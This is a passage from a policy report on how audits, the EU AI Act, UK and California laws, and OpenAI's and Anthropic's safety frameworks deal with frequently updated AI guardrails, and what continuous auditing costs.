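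Two of the proposal's contributors work at the company behind AIUC-1, and several others work for organisations that test AI systems, so some could gain from a larger market for audits. But the proposal is also quite strict with auditors. It calls for a body to inspect their work, and for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. Continuous auditing could increase that dependence, because an auditor with a multi-year contract has more to lose by annoying the client.

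### European rules for modified systems

The EU AI Act requires a provider to check that a high-risk AI system meets the law's requirements before selling it, a process called a conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

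For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, the Act does not count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan but involves less outside control. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no authority has to approve the list of planned changes first.

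A chat service for the general public is probably not high-risk, but a version sold to rank job applicants would be. The company could include guardrail retraining in that version's original assessment, with a test and a limit that every new version had to meet. If it later removed the guardrail from one step to make the product faster, it would have to determine whether that unplanned change affected compliance, such as with the Act's robustness requirement.

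These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. During 2026, the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. Systems already on the market generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A provider with an old, weak safeguard could therefore have a reason not to redesign it.

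The model behind the chat service may come under different rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, a provider that signs the code sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer be valid.

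A changing product needs a conditional statement like this one. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation, such as further training, access to new tools or a serious incident. If the provider causes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

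The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change is material, and customers don't normally see the full report. The code covers the provider's own safeguards, so it gives the chat service no evidence about a guardrail the service bought elsewhere.

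OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, sets out how the company intends to meet these duties. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used internally. It also covers California's law on frontier AI, so one set of company procedures can serve both jurisdictions.

Before a service covered by Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes a significant change to its design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. Replacing a guardrail could plausibly count as a significant change. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so whether it applies to a chatbot has depended on the chatbot's features. The service must also make the initial judgement of whether a change is significant.

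### California's auditors

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also publish their safety frameworks, review them every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. These duties concern models and company policies, so an update to a separate guardrail may not trigger any of them.

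On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. An auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's rules.

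The date will help a reader work out which guardrail the auditor could have seen, but the summary includes no retest interval and no rule that an audit lapses when the product changes. A customer could receive a lawful report about a guardrail that the company replaced months earlier.

To keep auditors independent, AB 1405 also bars them from seeking a job with the client during the audit, and from taking on an audit if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier draft would have banned auditors from working for the client for 12 months afterwards. The final summary has no such ban, although Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction.

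Under SB 813, the state will designate independent verification organisations for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, and working groups will help identify standards. A California Senate press release describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

An early draft of SB 813 would have given certification more legal weight. In an injury lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if a designated body had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury. The plaintiff could have tried to rebut this. The legislature dropped the presumption. If it had kept the presumption, courts dealing with weekly updates would have had to decide whether a certificate for one version covered the version that did the harm, and developers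 would have had a strong incentive to argue that updates were minor.

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers. These audits can examine whether a developer follows its release procedures, but the developer may replace its safeguards many times between audits.

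### What developers have committed to

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

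The guidelines include a procedure for challenging the safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the announcement. Someone other than the original author looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

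The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all affected training runs to take effect immediately if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published them.

Pausing is a clear response to a damaged argument, but it is easier for a training run than for a public service. OpenAI can stop a run without cutting off users, whereas pausing the chat service would mean refusing requests or going back to an older guardrail. The guidelines are also about training, so they don't commit OpenAI to renewing a safety case each time it updates a filter in ChatGPT.

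OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 came closer to that. It called for a new review when significant changes in how OpenAI deployed a model, such as adding features or letting customers fine-tune it, meant that the existing report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

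Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single improvement was large. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The requirement concerned what a model could do, but a similar one with a shorter interval would work for a guardrail.

### Cost and conflicting rules

Companies complain, with some justification, that audits and monitoring are expensive. The cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost the chat service at least $300,000, and repeating it for each of the 26 guardrail versions the company adopts in a year would cost at least $7.8 million. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

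Brundage and colleagues reply that automation could reduce these costs, and that an auditor can reuse tools and access arrangements once they are set up. They also accept lower levels of assurance where a mistaken audit would do less damage. For the chat service, it probably makes sense to audit the release process yearly and run automated tests on each version. The auditor's yearly bill would then depend much less on the number of releases.

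The objection about standards is harder to answer. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacks objective standards and a way to judge auditors' quality. It warned that a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which he argued businesses could not work without.

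The comparison with financial auditing is partly right, because a company's accounts also change every day. Financial auditors deal with this by testing controls over a period and checking a sample of transactions, much as a SOC 2 auditor does. But they also have detailed accounting rules and an established idea of which errors matter, and AI auditors don't yet have the equivalent for a retrained guardrail. The timetable partly addresses the Chamber's concern, because the standards work under SB 813 is due a year before AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors. A year could be too short if the working groups can't agree.

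Different rules in different places add to the cost. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that independent technical assessments should be a federal requirement, with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed both California bills and urged other states to converge on common safeguards that Congress could later adopt. It came to support some of the California bills it endorsed that day only after AI capabilities jumped.

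Until the rules converge, a company can at least avoid collecting the same evidence several times. The chat service could keep one record for each release, with the exact versions, test results, approval and any exceptions. A SOC 2 auditor could then sample those records, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could check them against the risk assessments, and a customer could see which guardrail the last test covered.
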